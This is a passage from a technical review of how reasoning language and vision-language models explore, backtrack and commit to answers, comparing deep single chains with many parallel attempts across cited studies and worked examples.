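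Much of the text that the training removed was redundant. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B used 64% fewer tokens after training, while its accuracy barely changed, from 95.6% to 95.7%. The procedure does not distinguish redundant text from harmful switching, because it never requires the original answer to be wrong.

Training a model to persist with a line of reasoning could also make it persist with a wrong one. To check this, Peng and colleagues had two of the models continue from a first thought that was wrong. After training, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 20.3% of the time, up from 13.2%, and Qwen3-8B did so 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%. The training did not reduce their ability to recover, but both still failed roughly three-quarters of the time or more.

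### Going over the same ground

*Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) defines a search as systematic if every move follows the rules of the problem, the search reaches a solution, and every state visited is needed either to reach a solution or to rule out alternatives. A model can therefore fail by skipping part of the search tree or by revisiting parts it has already finished.

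To show why skipping matters more on deep problems, they imagine a model searching a tree with two options at each step. Let d be the depth of the tree, m the number of solutions, and q the chance that the model keeps the branch leading to a given solution at each decision. With an ample budget, its chance of finding at least one solution is

P = 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With q = 0.9, this gives:

| Depth | One solution | Ten solutions |
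|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 14% | 77% |
| 50 | 0.6% | 6% |

A benchmark of shallow problems with many solutions would make this model look nearly perfect. The formula treats the paths to different solutions as independent, so it overstates success when those paths share early steps. The formula also describes a hypothetical model, so it does not measure how often real models skip branches.

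Lu and colleagues print traces in which models repeat failed attempts. In one puzzle, the goal is to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2) = 24. Another cycled through the same two failed attempts 90 times and ran out of tokens without answering. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović and colleagues (2025) call a similar pattern *rumination*. DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to ways of framing a problem that it had already explored, which made it harder to explore new ones.

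Repetition is common in failed traces, but it may not cause the failures. Maniparambil and colleagues found it in 33% of the failed puzzle traces, about as often as premature commitment. When they inserted two rounds of following a wrong path and backing out, accuracy did not change on either puzzle. Models may repeat themselves because they are already stuck, which would explain why Riddell and colleagues found repetition associated with wrong diagnoses. However, two rounds is a small amount of repetition, and the experiment does not cover loops that use up the whole token budget.

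### When more backtracking hurts

If models explored too little in general, more backtracking should help across tasks. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's larger ones. The first word of the reasoning strongly affects how these models continue. "Okay" tends to start a long trace with checks and changes of direction, while "To" tends to start a short, direct one. The researchers could therefore change the reasoning style by supplying the first word.

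On arithmetic in an unfamiliar number base, the models usually reasoned directly, and making them start with words such as "Okay" raised performance by up to 60%. In one example, an 8-billion-parameter model had to add 66 and 50 in base 7. By default, it carried a digit incorrectly and answered 116. When made to start with "Okay", it converted the numbers to base 10 and added them, then repeated the sum in base 7, and got the correct answer, 146, both ways.

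On questions about capital cities, the models tended to reason at length by default, but did better with short, direct reasoning. Asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered Athens when it had to start with "The". When it started with "Okay", it recalled Athens, then brought up Thessaloniki, went back and forth between them, and chose Thessaloniki. Considering a second city did harm because the model had no way to check it, whereas it could check a sum by a second method. The first word also changes the length and style of the reasoning, so backtracking may not account for the whole difference.

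### Which fault has the best support

The strongest causal evidence is for premature commitment, and it comes from puzzles that become unsolvable after one wrong early step. Inserting such a step clearly lowers accuracy, but by the rough estimate above, these steps account for only a small part of the failures on hard boards. The harm comes from the model failing to notice and undo the wrong step, so listing more options at the start would help only if the model could also tell which were wrong.

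There is moderate evidence that models abandon lines of reasoning too soon in competition mathematics, where SteadyThought produced small gains in all four models. Repetition clearly wastes tokens, but there is little evidence that it causes wrong answers unless it exhausts the token budget.

In diagnosis, weaker models often fail to test the right cause. Stronger models usually do test it, and their errors come more from failing to work out what each hypothesis predicts. On simple factual questions, considering more alternatives can make answers worse. All of this evidence comes from reasoning over text, and whether models commit too early to one interpretation of an image is a separate question.

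## Whether slow reasoning makes multimodal models less truthful

The claim that reasoning models get images wrong because they search depth-first comes from Fang, Cao and colleagues (2025), whose paper *When Slower Isn't Truer* was first posted that May under a different title. They built TruthfulVQA, a set of questions about misleading images, and found that reasoning models did worse on it than comparable chat models. They measured this gap but inferred that depth-first search explains it, and other studies offer different explanations for why reasoning might lower accuracy.

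### The TruthfulVQA test

TruthfulVQA has 5,000 images. People selected 4,500 from the web, and image generators produced the other 500. The images cover eight kinds of visual deception, including optical illusions, cropped objects and doctored photographs. Fifty annotators wrote three questions per image, with four answer options each, and at least five people checked every item.

| Level | What the question does | Example |
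|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about something plainly visible | "How many people are in the image?" |
| 2 | Adds a misleading cue | "Approximately how far is the sun from the person's foot?" |
| 3 | Reasons from a false premise | Horses have the intelligence of a five-year-old child, so can they now sit and play the accordion? |

The level 2 example works if the camera angle makes the sun appear to touch the foot, which invites an answer in centimetres.

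Fang and colleagues tested more than 50 models, all from April 2025 or earlier. Mean accuracy was 81.85% at level 1, 55.37% at level 2 and 44.96% at level 3, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy may have fallen partly because the questions got harder, since the levels differ in more than wording. This doesn't affect the comparison between chat and reasoning models, because both answered the same questions.

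Accuracy doesn't show how narrowly a model got a question right or wrong, so Fang and colleagues also used *logits*, the raw scores that a model gives the options before converting them to probabilities. The logit advantage at level i is the correct option's score minus the highest score among the wrong options:

Aᵢ = ℓᵢ(correct) − max ℓᵢ(wrong)

The *logit advantage loss* between levels i and j is Aᵢ − Aⱼ. Here is an example with invented scores:

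| | Correct option | Best wrong option | Other options | Advantage | Advantage ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 and 0 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Level 2 | 6 | 7 | 2 and −1 | −1 | −1/8 = −0.125 |

The loss is 3 − (−1) = 4. The correct option lost two points and the best wrong option gained two, so each accounts for half of the loss. Because models score on different scales, Fang and colleagues divide each advantage by the range between the highest and lowest scores, which gives a normalised loss of 0.5 in this example. The normalised loss can't exceed 2.

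Fang and colleagues compared three reasoning models with chat counterparts. The reasoning models generally had larger losses than their counterparts. QVQ-72B had the largest loss (0.89), followed by Mulberry-Qwen2-VL-7B (0.71) and Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking (0.53). QVQ-72B also ranked among the lowest models on open-ended versions of the questions. To produce that ranking, they trained a separate judge model, which matched human preferences on 88.4% of 812 test pairs.

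### The depth-first claim

Fang and colleagues infer that reasoning models settle on an initial interpretation and elaborate on it ("depth-first"), while chat models consider several ("breadth-first"). They illustrate this with a picture of a man beside a door. Monsters from the film *Monsters, Inc.* seem to be coming through it, but they are part of a 3D artwork. The prompt begins with a long passage about how hosts prepare for guests and ends with the question of whether the man invited the monsters to visit.

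The chat model Qwen2.5-VL-72B answers that the monsters are painted on the wall, so there was no literal invitation. QVQ-72B also recognises the film characters, but it describes the man as welcoming them and concludes that he appears to have invited them. QVQ-72B seems to commit early to a wrong reading, but the chat model's answer isn't breadth-first either. It correctly calls the image an artistic creation in its first sentence and never considers another reading.

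The paper also tests two predictions of the depth-first account. The first is that a model that keeps elaborating a single reading should become overconfident in it. Chat models had calibration errors between 0.16 and 0.25, and reasoning models had higher ones. For example, the error was 0.188 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 0.325 for QVQ-72B. However, calibration gets worse whenever accuracy falls and confidence does not. If two models always state 90% confidence, and one is right 71% of the time and the other 57%, their calibration errors are 0.19 and 0.33, regardless of the order in which they searched.

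The other prediction is that chat models should become less accurate when made to reason step by step. Fang and colleagues tried this with five chat models, and accuracy fell by 2.8 to 8.3 percentage points. This is their best evidence, because each model's parameters stayed the same and the drop must therefore come from the change in prompting. They conclude that reasoning in a single sequence is itself the risk. But the prompt also makes the text longer and gives the model more chances to add irrelevant considerations, so several other explanations predict the same drop.

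Neither test measures the order in which a model considers interpretations. Fang and colleagues suggest that breadth-first methods may make models more truthful, but they did not try one. A direct test would have a model write out several interpretations of an image before choosing one, and compare its answers with those from a single line of reasoning of the same length.

The comparison between QVQ-72B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B is also unreliable because QVQ-72B may simply be a weaker model. The paper describes its reasoning models as fine-tuned versions of their chat counterparts, but it lists QVQ-72B as released in December 2024 and Qwen2.5-VL in January 2025, so QVQ-72B can't be a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. *MMR-Life* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave both models multiple-choice questions about everyday scenes. The questions were not designed to mislead, and QVQ-72B scored 31.1%,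 compared with 40.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

Fang and colleagues also report that larger reasoning models lose more logit advantage. This trend is based on the three losses above, and the models come from different families and were trained differently. Three unrelated values would increase with model size by chance one time in six.

### Fading attention to the image

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* that as a model's written reasoning gets longer, the model pays less attention to the image and relies more on what is usually true. This explanation doesn't involve search. Attention here refers to the weights that set how much each earlier token, including the tokens that encode the image, contributes to the next one.

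Eight reasoning models did worse overall than the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from on five benchmarks that test whether a model describes things that aren't in the image. This was true at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The reasoning models also gave less attention to the image than the original models.

To vary the length of the reasoning, Liu and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over long chains and over short ones. Adding a multiple of the difference between the two averages while the model writes makes its reasoning longer, and subtracting it makes the reasoning shorter. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell. Mathematical questions benefited from longer reasoning than questions about what an image shows did. Leaving the reasoning empty also lowered accuracy.

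These experiments show that length matters, but they do not show that fading attention causes the errors. Attention weights always sum to one, so the image's share tends to shrink as the text gets longer, even if the model still uses the relevant information in the image. The chains were also short, at most 300 tokens for perception questions and 600 for reasoning questions, so the results may not apply to models that write thousands of tokens.

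The study also gives a better comparison of model sizes than TruthfulVQA does, because Ocean-R1 comes in two sizes trained on the same amounts of data. The larger version scored 62.3% on perception questions, compared with 52.8% for the smaller one, and also did better on reasoning questions.

### When a wrong answer becomes fixed

Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, measured when a model commits to an answer. They collected multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly after writing a chain-of-thought. They cut each chain at five points, from beginning to end, and computed how strongly the model favoured each option at each cut.

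In 33.8% of the errors, the wrong option that the model eventually chose was ahead by the midpoint and stayed ahead. In the rest, it took a lasting lead later, so early commitment is common but doesn't account for most of this model's errors. The 33.8% can include errors where the wrong option led before the model had written anything, and reasoning can't have caused those.

On average, the correct option initially scored slightly higher than the wrong one (0.285 compared with 0.268), but a quarter of the way through the chain it scored lower (0.266 compared with 0.285). The sample contains only questions that ended in a wrong answer, so it leaves out every question on which reasoning moved the model from a wrong option to the right one. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning does more harm than good.

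Pan and colleagues also tested whether the image still influenced the model. At each cut, they replaced it with a blank, blurred or unrelated picture, keeping the question and reasoning unchanged. They measured the real image's support for an option by how much the option's score dropped. Between the start and end of the chain, that support rose from 0.036 to 0.074 for the correct option and fell from 0.026 to 0.015 for the wrong one. The image still favored the correct answer, but the written reasoning outweighed it. If the image had simply lost influence as the text grew, its support for the correct option should have fallen too.

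This suggested a repair that keeps the reasoning as it is and recomputes only the final answer, moving some attention from the text that supports the current answer to relevant parts of the image. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7.2% to 17.8% of wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and made 1.4% to 3.4% of right ones wrong. Giving the text too much weight therefore explains some errors, but more than 80% of this model's wrong answers remained wrong on every benchmark.

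### Planting a false observation

Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested early commitment more directly by inserting one false sentence about the image at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue. In one case, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly answered that a cap was black without the inserted sentence, but answered red when its reasoning began with a false sentence describing the cap as red.

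The experiment covered ten open-weight reasoning models, including Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, which are more than a year newer than the models tested on TruthfulVQA. It used only questions that each model could answer unaided. As a control, Lyu and colleagues inserted a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully, and accuracy stayed at 94% to 96%. They also replaced the image with text containing the same facts, to see whether the models would catch the false sentence more easily.

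| Type of question | Right answer despite the false sentence, with image | The same, with text instead of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scenes | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Pages of mathematics | 78% | 87% |

The models differed widely. On natural scenes, Gemma-4-26B gave the right answer 84% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL only 16%. Uncertainty about the image doesn't explain the failures, because even when the models had originally answered with more than 99% probability, they recovered only 47.5% of the time on average.

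The comparison with text is a problem for the depth-first account. If writing step by step made models stick to a false start, they should stick to it whether the evidence comes as an image or as text. On natural scenes, nine of the ten models recovered more often with text, while Qwen3.6-35B recovered 52% of the time with text and 59% with the image. Most of these models can abandon a false start, but they often fail to check it against an image.

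The experiment also provides evidence against fading attention, at least early in the reasoning. When models adopted the false claim, their attention to the image over the first 100 tokens after the false sentence was at least 74% of what it was when they recovered. In nine of 12 combinations of model and question type, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Two methods of increasing attention to the image changed the recovery rate by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. However, 100 tokens is too short to show whether attention fades over a long chain.

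The models rarely questioned the false sentence. In a sample of 3,000 traces, models that ended with the false answer almost never mentioned a conflict with the image. They had more trouble rejecting a false sentence that began "Looking at the image" than a bare statement, perhaps because the opening suggested that they had already checked the image.

Lyu and colleagues then trained two models on examples in which the reasoning checks the false sentence against the image and corrects it. InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate rose from 61.1% to 88.4%, and MiMo-VL-7B's from 70.3% to 85.2%. Training on the same questions with true sentences raised InternVL's rate only to 69.6% and lowered MiMo's to 58.8%, so the improvement came mainly from the examples of checking. The improvement also carried over to the "Looking at the image" wording.

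This experiment, like the Bridges puzzles with planted wrong starts, measures how well a model recovers from a mistake it didn't make. It can't show how often models make such mistakes themselves. It also doesn't show that reasoning models are less truthful than chat models, because all ten models tested were reasoning models.

### Reading too much into an image

A model can also go wrong by considering too much. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Once Correct, Still Wrong* with 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each image came with one true statement and two plausible false ones, and the model judged each statement separately. For one image, the true statement identifies a traditional khanjar, a type of dagger, and a false one calls it a hunting knife.

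Their main measure is how often a model that accepts the true statement about an image also accepts at least one false statement about it. If a model accepts the true statement for 90 images and also accepts a false one for 18 of them, the rate is 20%. The table shows how this rate changed when models reasoned before answering instead of explaining their answers afterward.

| Model | English | Modern Standard Arabic | Egyptian and Levantine Arabic |
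|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8% → 12% | 11% → 15% | 14% → 17% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18% → 16% | 27% → 23% | 31% → 24% |
| Fanar-Oryx | 12% → 13% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 39% |
| AIN | 11% → 25% | 35% → 66% | 43% → 63% |

The paper's abstract says reasoning first consistently increases these errors, but Gemma-3-27B made fewer of them in every language when it reasoned first. Only the two models with extra training in Arabic had large increases. Fanar-Oryx also accepted more true statements in Arabic when it reasoned first, so part of its increase may be a greater tendency to answer "true".

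Mousi and colleagues suggest that reasoning before answering leads models to explore other interpretations and add requirements that the question doesn't contain. In one example, Qwen3-VL-32B had to judge the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cooking and visible in a picture of chicken biryani. When it answered first, its answer was "true". When it reasoned first, it identified the star anise but answered "false", on the grounds that the spice is more typical of South and East Asian cooking.

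The example shows how background knowledge can override a correct reading of an image, but the statement did make a claim about cooking, so rejecting it on that ground isn't wholly unreasonable. Mousi and colleagues blame models for considering too many interpretations, which is almost the opposite of Fang and colleagues' explanation that they consider too few, but neither study counted the interpretations.

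*Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) provides some support for the second view. Ma, Suo and colleagues divided reasoning steps, mainly from R1-Onevision-7B, into ordinary ones and "divergent" ones, in which the model follows associations instead of describing what it sees. GPT-5 proposed the labels and three people checked them. Invented details were about five times as common in the divergent steps as in the ordinary ones.

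This is a reason for caution about encouraging a model to think more freely about an image, but it isn't a test of breadth-first search, because a model that follows one association after another may never compare two interpretations. The labels may also explain part of the difference, because a step that mentions something absent from the image is more likely to look associative.

### Where thinking helps

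On general image questions, reasoning usually improves accuracy. In *When to Think and When to Look*, Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) compared InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models with and without their thinking modes on MMMU, a benchmark with questions from 30 subjects. They sampled ten answers to each question. Thinking raised overall accuracy at every model size, with the largest gains in smaller models. The InternVL3.5 models used the same weights in both modes, with only the prompt changed, so their gains came from the reasoning itself.

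Thinking helped most in subjects that need calculation or several steps of deduction, such as physics and engineering. In literature, history, art and music, where questions depend more on recognition, the larger models often did as well or better without it. On one question, Qwen3-VL-32B's thinking version failed all ten times, while the ordinary version gave the right answer in a single token.

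These results are compatible with the losses on TruthfulVQA. Many TruthfulVQA questions need only recognition and contain a misleading suggestion, so there is little to work out, and reasoning can build on the suggestion. The results also match the earlier finding about capital cities, where longer reasoning gave a model more chances to abandon a correct answer it already had.

The evidence from everyday photographs is mixed. On MMR-Life, which has about seven images per question, GPT-5 scored 58.7% and the best closed chat model, GPT-4.1, scored 48.2%. Closed reasoning models generally did better than closed chat models, but open ones gained little. These comparisons involve different models, so they don't isolate the effect of reasoning.

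Bi and colleagues also looked for differences between successful and unsuccessful reasoning about images. At each step, they measured how much easier the next word was to predict with the real image than with random noise in its place. In chains that led to correct answers, the real image helped more, and it kept helping throughout instead of only at the start.

They used this to design a method that inserts a phrase such as "Looking back at the image" when the model's wording suggests uncertainty. On MMMU, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 73.0% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and from 75.3% to 81.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version, with about a third fewer tokens. They chose the phrases using the same questions, which may inflate these gains, but accuracy also rose by 1.2 to 5.2 points on five other benchmarks. The timing matters, because inserting the phrases at fixed intervals made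 the 4-billion-parameter model worse.

A second version of the method added some breadth. After each look back, the model wrote several short continuations and kept the one that depended most on the image. Compared with looking back alone, this raised the 8-billion-parameter model's MMMU score from 73.0% to 74.2% but lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's from 81.7% to 79.2%. The larger model's improvement therefore came mostly from returning to the image within a single line of reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the view that reasoning along a single line is the problem.

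## When a problem rewards depth and when it rewards breadth

A model with a budget of 16,000 tokens for a problem can write one chain of that length, make sixteen separate attempts of 1,000 tokens each, or do something in between. Researchers call the first *sequential scaling* and the second *parallel scaling*. These are the forms that depth and breadth usually take in practice, though neither is a pure depth-first or breadth-first search. Studies disagree about which works better, largely because they use different tasks, models and measures of success.

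Comparing methods at equal numbers of tokens also gives one long chain more computation than several short ones. Each new token attends to every earlier one in its chain, so one chain of 10,000 tokens involves about 50 million pairs of tokens, while ten chains of 1,000 involve about 5 million. Attention is only part of a model's computation, so the total differs by less than a factor of ten.

### Problems that need a long chain

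Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, built a problem on which short attempts are nearly useless, however many a model makes. The input lists, in random order, the links between numbered points, which form two separate networks of the same shape. The model must say which of two candidate end points is in the same network as a starting point s, and a random guess is right half the time.

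In the simplest version, each network is a single line of L links. Mirtaheri and colleagues idealise a chain-of-thought as a series of lookups, each revealing the neighbours of one point. With L − 1 lookups, a model can always find the answer. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, it cannot trace a connection from s to either candidate, and its accuracy is exactly 50%. Taking a majority vote over many attempts doesn't help, because each answer is still a guess.

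A harder version, the *bridge graph*, has d stages. Each stage offers a short route of l links and a long one of 2l links to the next junction, and the model can't see in advance which is which. For any δ between 0 and 1, Mirtaheri and colleagues prove two results about algorithms that start at s and look up only points they have already encountered:

- With (1 + δ) × 2ld lookups, some algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − exp(−dδ²/2).
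- With at most (1 − δ) × 1.5ld lookups, no algorithm succeeds with probability above 1/2 + exp(−3dδ²/4).

Choosing at random between the two routes takes 1.5l links per stage on average, so a chain with a smaller budget must happen to pick the shorter route at many junctions. Short chains can therefore fail even when their budget exceeds the ld links of the shortest route.

The second result limits voting because a short chain's advantage over guessing shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of votes needed rises with the inverse square of that advantage. To be right 95% of the time, a majority vote needs about 6,800 chains if each is right 51% of the time, and about 680,000 if each is right 50.1% of the time. The length a single chain needs to solve the problem grows only in proportion to d.

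The lookup model is a simplification, and Mirtaheri and colleagues have not proved that real language models fit it. They also give a cruder result about transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential operations before it writes a token, and counting votes adds hardly any. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, the accuracy of a vote over chains of constant length therefore stays close to 50% on large networks, unless the number of chains grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size. A single chain of polynomial length is enough, because the model can use it to write out a breadth-first search.

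The experiments used small transformers trained on bridge graphs with added dead ends. Some models learned from shortest routes only, others from direct but not always shortest paths, and others from complete depth-first searches, including the wrong turns. At a depth of five, the models trained on full searches found a valid path every time, those trained on direct paths did so 11.16% of the time, and those trained on shortest routes never did.

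The shortest-route models in effect picked exits at random. The first junction has three exits and each later one has four unexplored ones, so the chance of taking the short route throughout is 1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)). The table uses this formula to show how many attempts would give an even chance of at least one success. The last row covers a greater depth than the experiments tested.

| Depth | Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance |
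|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 48 | 33 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | 532 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | about 545,000 |

Three existing models with 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3-32B, behaved similarly on a small bridge graph. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they first described their plan, and voting helped only beyond that length. For the small model trained on full searches, a longer chain beat additional chains at every total token budget. Mirtaheri and colleagues still conclude that once chains are long enough, extra attempts help more than extra length, which has diminishing returns.

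Long sequences of easy steps also favour a single chain. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each of 100 common words, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The task requires only looking up and adding, with no planning. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than six words at once with 80% accuracy. Among reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

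To see whether voting could replace reasoning, Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B keep a running total, with two new words per turn. They sampled as many direct answers as would fit into the tokens of an average chain-of-thought and took a majority vote. Accuracy rose slightly but stayed far below the model's accuracy with a chain-of-thought. They call this evidence preliminary, and it comes from one model. Voting probably helped so little because a model that can't do the additions without writing them down won't necessarily produce the correct total most often.

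When a model works in sequence, early errors can lead to later ones, a risk that separate attempts avoid. When Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a model's earlier answers, it made more errors in later turns, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3's reasoning models were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. However, the conversation history included only their earlier answers, not their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how these models respond to mistakes within a single chain of reasoning.

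### Problems where more attempts win

Countdown is a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. Given 74, 24, 36 and 44 and a target of 18, a player could calculate 74 + 24 = 98, then 36 + 44 = 80, then 98 − 80 = 18. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used this game in *Stream of Search (SoS)* to test whether a language model can learn to search from examples of searches. They wrote a program that attempted 500,000 puzzles with 12 variants of breadth-first and depth-first search and recorded each search as text, including the dead ends. Only about 57% of the searches reached the target.

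A 250-million-parameter model trained on these texts solved 51.27% of new puzzles. An identical model trained only on correct solutions solved 25.73%, even though its training data contained 500,000 correct solutions and the first model's contained only 285,000. Training the search model further on its own results raised its accuracy by five or six percentage points. It also solved about 4% of a set of difficult puzzles that none of the 12 search variants had solved.

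This comparison favoured search because the search model could try many options in one long output, while the other model wrote a single short solution. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, therefore gave both kinds of model the same computation budget. One model learned from depth-first searches and wrote chains of up to 4,096 tokens. The other learned from correct solutions and made as many separate attempts as that budget allowed. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was right, which is reasonable for a game where a program can check solutions instantly.

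On Countdown, separate attempts now won at every budget. The result reversed on hard Sudoku puzzles, where backtracking won.

Qin and colleagues found two reasons why backtracking performed poorly on Countdown. First, the model tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles as the depth-first program it learned from, whereas the direct model needed at most ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. Training on a mixture of 32 search strategies helped, but backtracking still didn't outperform separate attempts. Second, the model wrote out steps it could have done internally. When the training texts left out the last step of each search path, backtracking performed about as well as separate attempts.

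Depth may explain why Sudoku is different. A Countdown puzzle with four numbers takes three operations, while these Sudoku grids have about 60 empty cells. With 90% accuracy per step and no corrections, a model completes three steps correctly 73% of the time, so ten attempts almost always include a success. It completes 60 steps correctly 0.18% of the time, and ten attempts raise that to 1.8%. A model that can undo a wrong entry doesn't have to start again after each mistake.

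However, the two games also differ in the quality of the training searches. The program that generated them solved 57% of the Countdown puzzles and 98% of the Sudoku puzzles. Larger backtracking models did better on Sudoku but not on Countdown, where the smaller ones were already close to the limit set by the program's own success rate. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the reversal comes from depth alone.

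After reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of Countdown puzzles with its full budget, more than the program it had learned from. The direct model improved to about 42% on its first attempt, but its attempts became so similar that sampling more of them helped much less than before. Repeated sampling from a model trained this way may therefore help less than its first-attempt accuracy suggests.

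### Reasoning models on mathematics

The models in those experiments had at most 250 million parameters and played one game each. Studies of much larger reasoning models on competition mathematics have reached opposite conclusions.

In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested QwQ and R1-Distill-32b (a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs) on 90 AIME problems. To lengthen a chain, they removed its final answer, added "Wait" or "Alternatively", and let the model continue, up to 40 times. For comparison, they drew ten separate solutions. With the same number of tokens, separate solutions raised coverage much more than longer chains did in both models.

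Forced revision did poorly because the models rarely corrected themselves. In all five models tested this way, revision turned a wrong answer into a right one less than 10% of the time. R1-Distill-32b kept 72% of its original wrong answers. QwQ changed its answers more readily, but turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to control the length of its reasoning. Each prompt included an instruction such as "Think for 1024 tokens". The reward for a response was

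(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

So a correct answer that missed the requested length by 1,000 tokens scored 0.7 instead of 1. On mathematics, a longer chain was almost always more accurate than a majority vote over shorter chains with the same total number of tokens. Voting still improved accuracy, by more than ten points in some cases.

Zeng and colleagues lengthened reasoning by making models continue after they had finished, while L1 learned to plan its reasoning for the length available. L1 was also asked for only 512 to 3,600 tokens, whereas Zeng and colleagues allowed up to 32,000. In one of L1's examples, the 512-token solution set up the problem correctly but made an addition error at the end, which the 3,600-token version avoided. A model that is short of tokens benefits from having more, but one that has already finished its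 solution may have little to add.

The measures also differed, since a vote among separate attempts decided L1's answer, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that separate attempts had an advantage in coverage, which measures whether at least one attempt was correct. When they compared final answers instead, revision helped R1-Distill-32b up to about 10,000 total tokens, but not beyond that.

### How the model affects the choice

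The best split also depends on how a model distributes its attempts among approaches, such as induction or direct calculation. Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2026) analyse a budget of N attempts in *Know Thy Reasoner*, earlier titled *Your Model Diversity, Not Method, Determines Reasoning Strategy*. A share α goes to exploration, meaning ordinary sampling to discover approaches, and the rest use the best approach found.

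Let π be the probability that an ordinary attempt uses the best approach, θ the success rate of that approach, and θ̄ the average success rate of ordinary attempts. The quality ratio R measures how much more an attempt with the best approach is worth:

R = log(1 − θ) / log(1 − θ̄)

Their first proposition sets two limits on α:

- The split does at least as well as ordinary sampling if and only if α ≤ 1 − 1/R.
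- Exploration finds the best approach with probability at least 1 − η if and only if α ≥ log(1/η) / (N × log(1/(1 − π))).

The first limit comes from comparing the chance that every attempt fails under the split, (1 − θ)^((1−α)N), with the same chance under ordinary sampling, (1 − θ̄)^N. The second comes from requiring that the chance that exploration never uses the best approach, (1 − π)^(αN), be at most η.

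If the best approach succeeds 30% of the time, the average attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and 10% of attempts use the best approach, then R is about 3.4. The table shows the limits for a 95% chance of finding the best approach.

| Budget | Exploration needed | Exploration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 attempts | 28.4 attempts, or 44% | 45.1 attempts, or 70% |
| 16 attempts | 28.4 attempts, or 178% | 11.3 attempts, or 70% |

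With 64 attempts, using 44% to 70% of them for exploration works. With 16 attempts, no split works, because exploration alone would need more than 16. The smallest budget that satisfies both limits is 42 attempts, with 29 used for exploration.

The proposition doesn't quantify the benefit. In this example, 64 ordinary attempts already include a success 99.9% of the time, which leaves almost no room for improvement. The benefit is larger on harder problems. If the success rates are 3% and 1% instead of 30% and 10%, 64 ordinary attempts succeed 47% of the time. Using 29 attempts for exploration and 35 for the best approach succeeds about 62% of the time, even if every failure to find that approach counts as a failure to solve the problem.

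These calculations depend on the strong assumption that the model or its user recognises the best approach once it appears. In the first example, 29 exploratory attempts would include about three with the best approach, and on average only one of those would succeed. The other 26 would produce about two successes. Such a small sample can't reliably show which approach is best, so the method needs some other way to score approaches. If a program can check answers, the first success already solves the problem.

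The second proposition asks when a model should change its approach after a failure. Suppose it can make two attempts at a problem with m possible approaches. After a failed first attempt, it switches with probability ρ to one of the other approaches, chosen at random. Compared with keeping the same approach, the chance of solving the problem changes by

ρ × Σ πᵢ (1 − θᵢ) (θ̄₋ᵢ − θᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the chance of starting with approach i, θᵢ is its success rate, and θ̄₋ᵢ is the average success rate of the other approaches. Switching helps when the sum is positive, which means that a model that fails has probably chosen a below-average approach.

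For example, suppose a model gets two attempts at a problem, and approach A succeeds 10% of the time while approach B succeeds 40% of the time. If the model starts with A 80% of the time, always switching after a failure, rather than retrying the same approach, raises its chance of success from 28% to 46%. If it starts with B 80% of the time, switching lowers the chance from 55% to 46%. Writing "wait" and trying something else could therefore help one model and harm another. Choraria and colleagues did not test this proposition, because it is hard to tell from a trace whether "wait" marks a real change of approach.

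One experiment tested how eight *checkpoints*, or saved versions of models, respond to splitting the budget. It used 1,024 very hard mathematics problems, with 16 attempts per problem. The checkpoints came from three model families. Base versions had learned only to predict text, instruct versions had also learned to follow instructions, and RLVR versions had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

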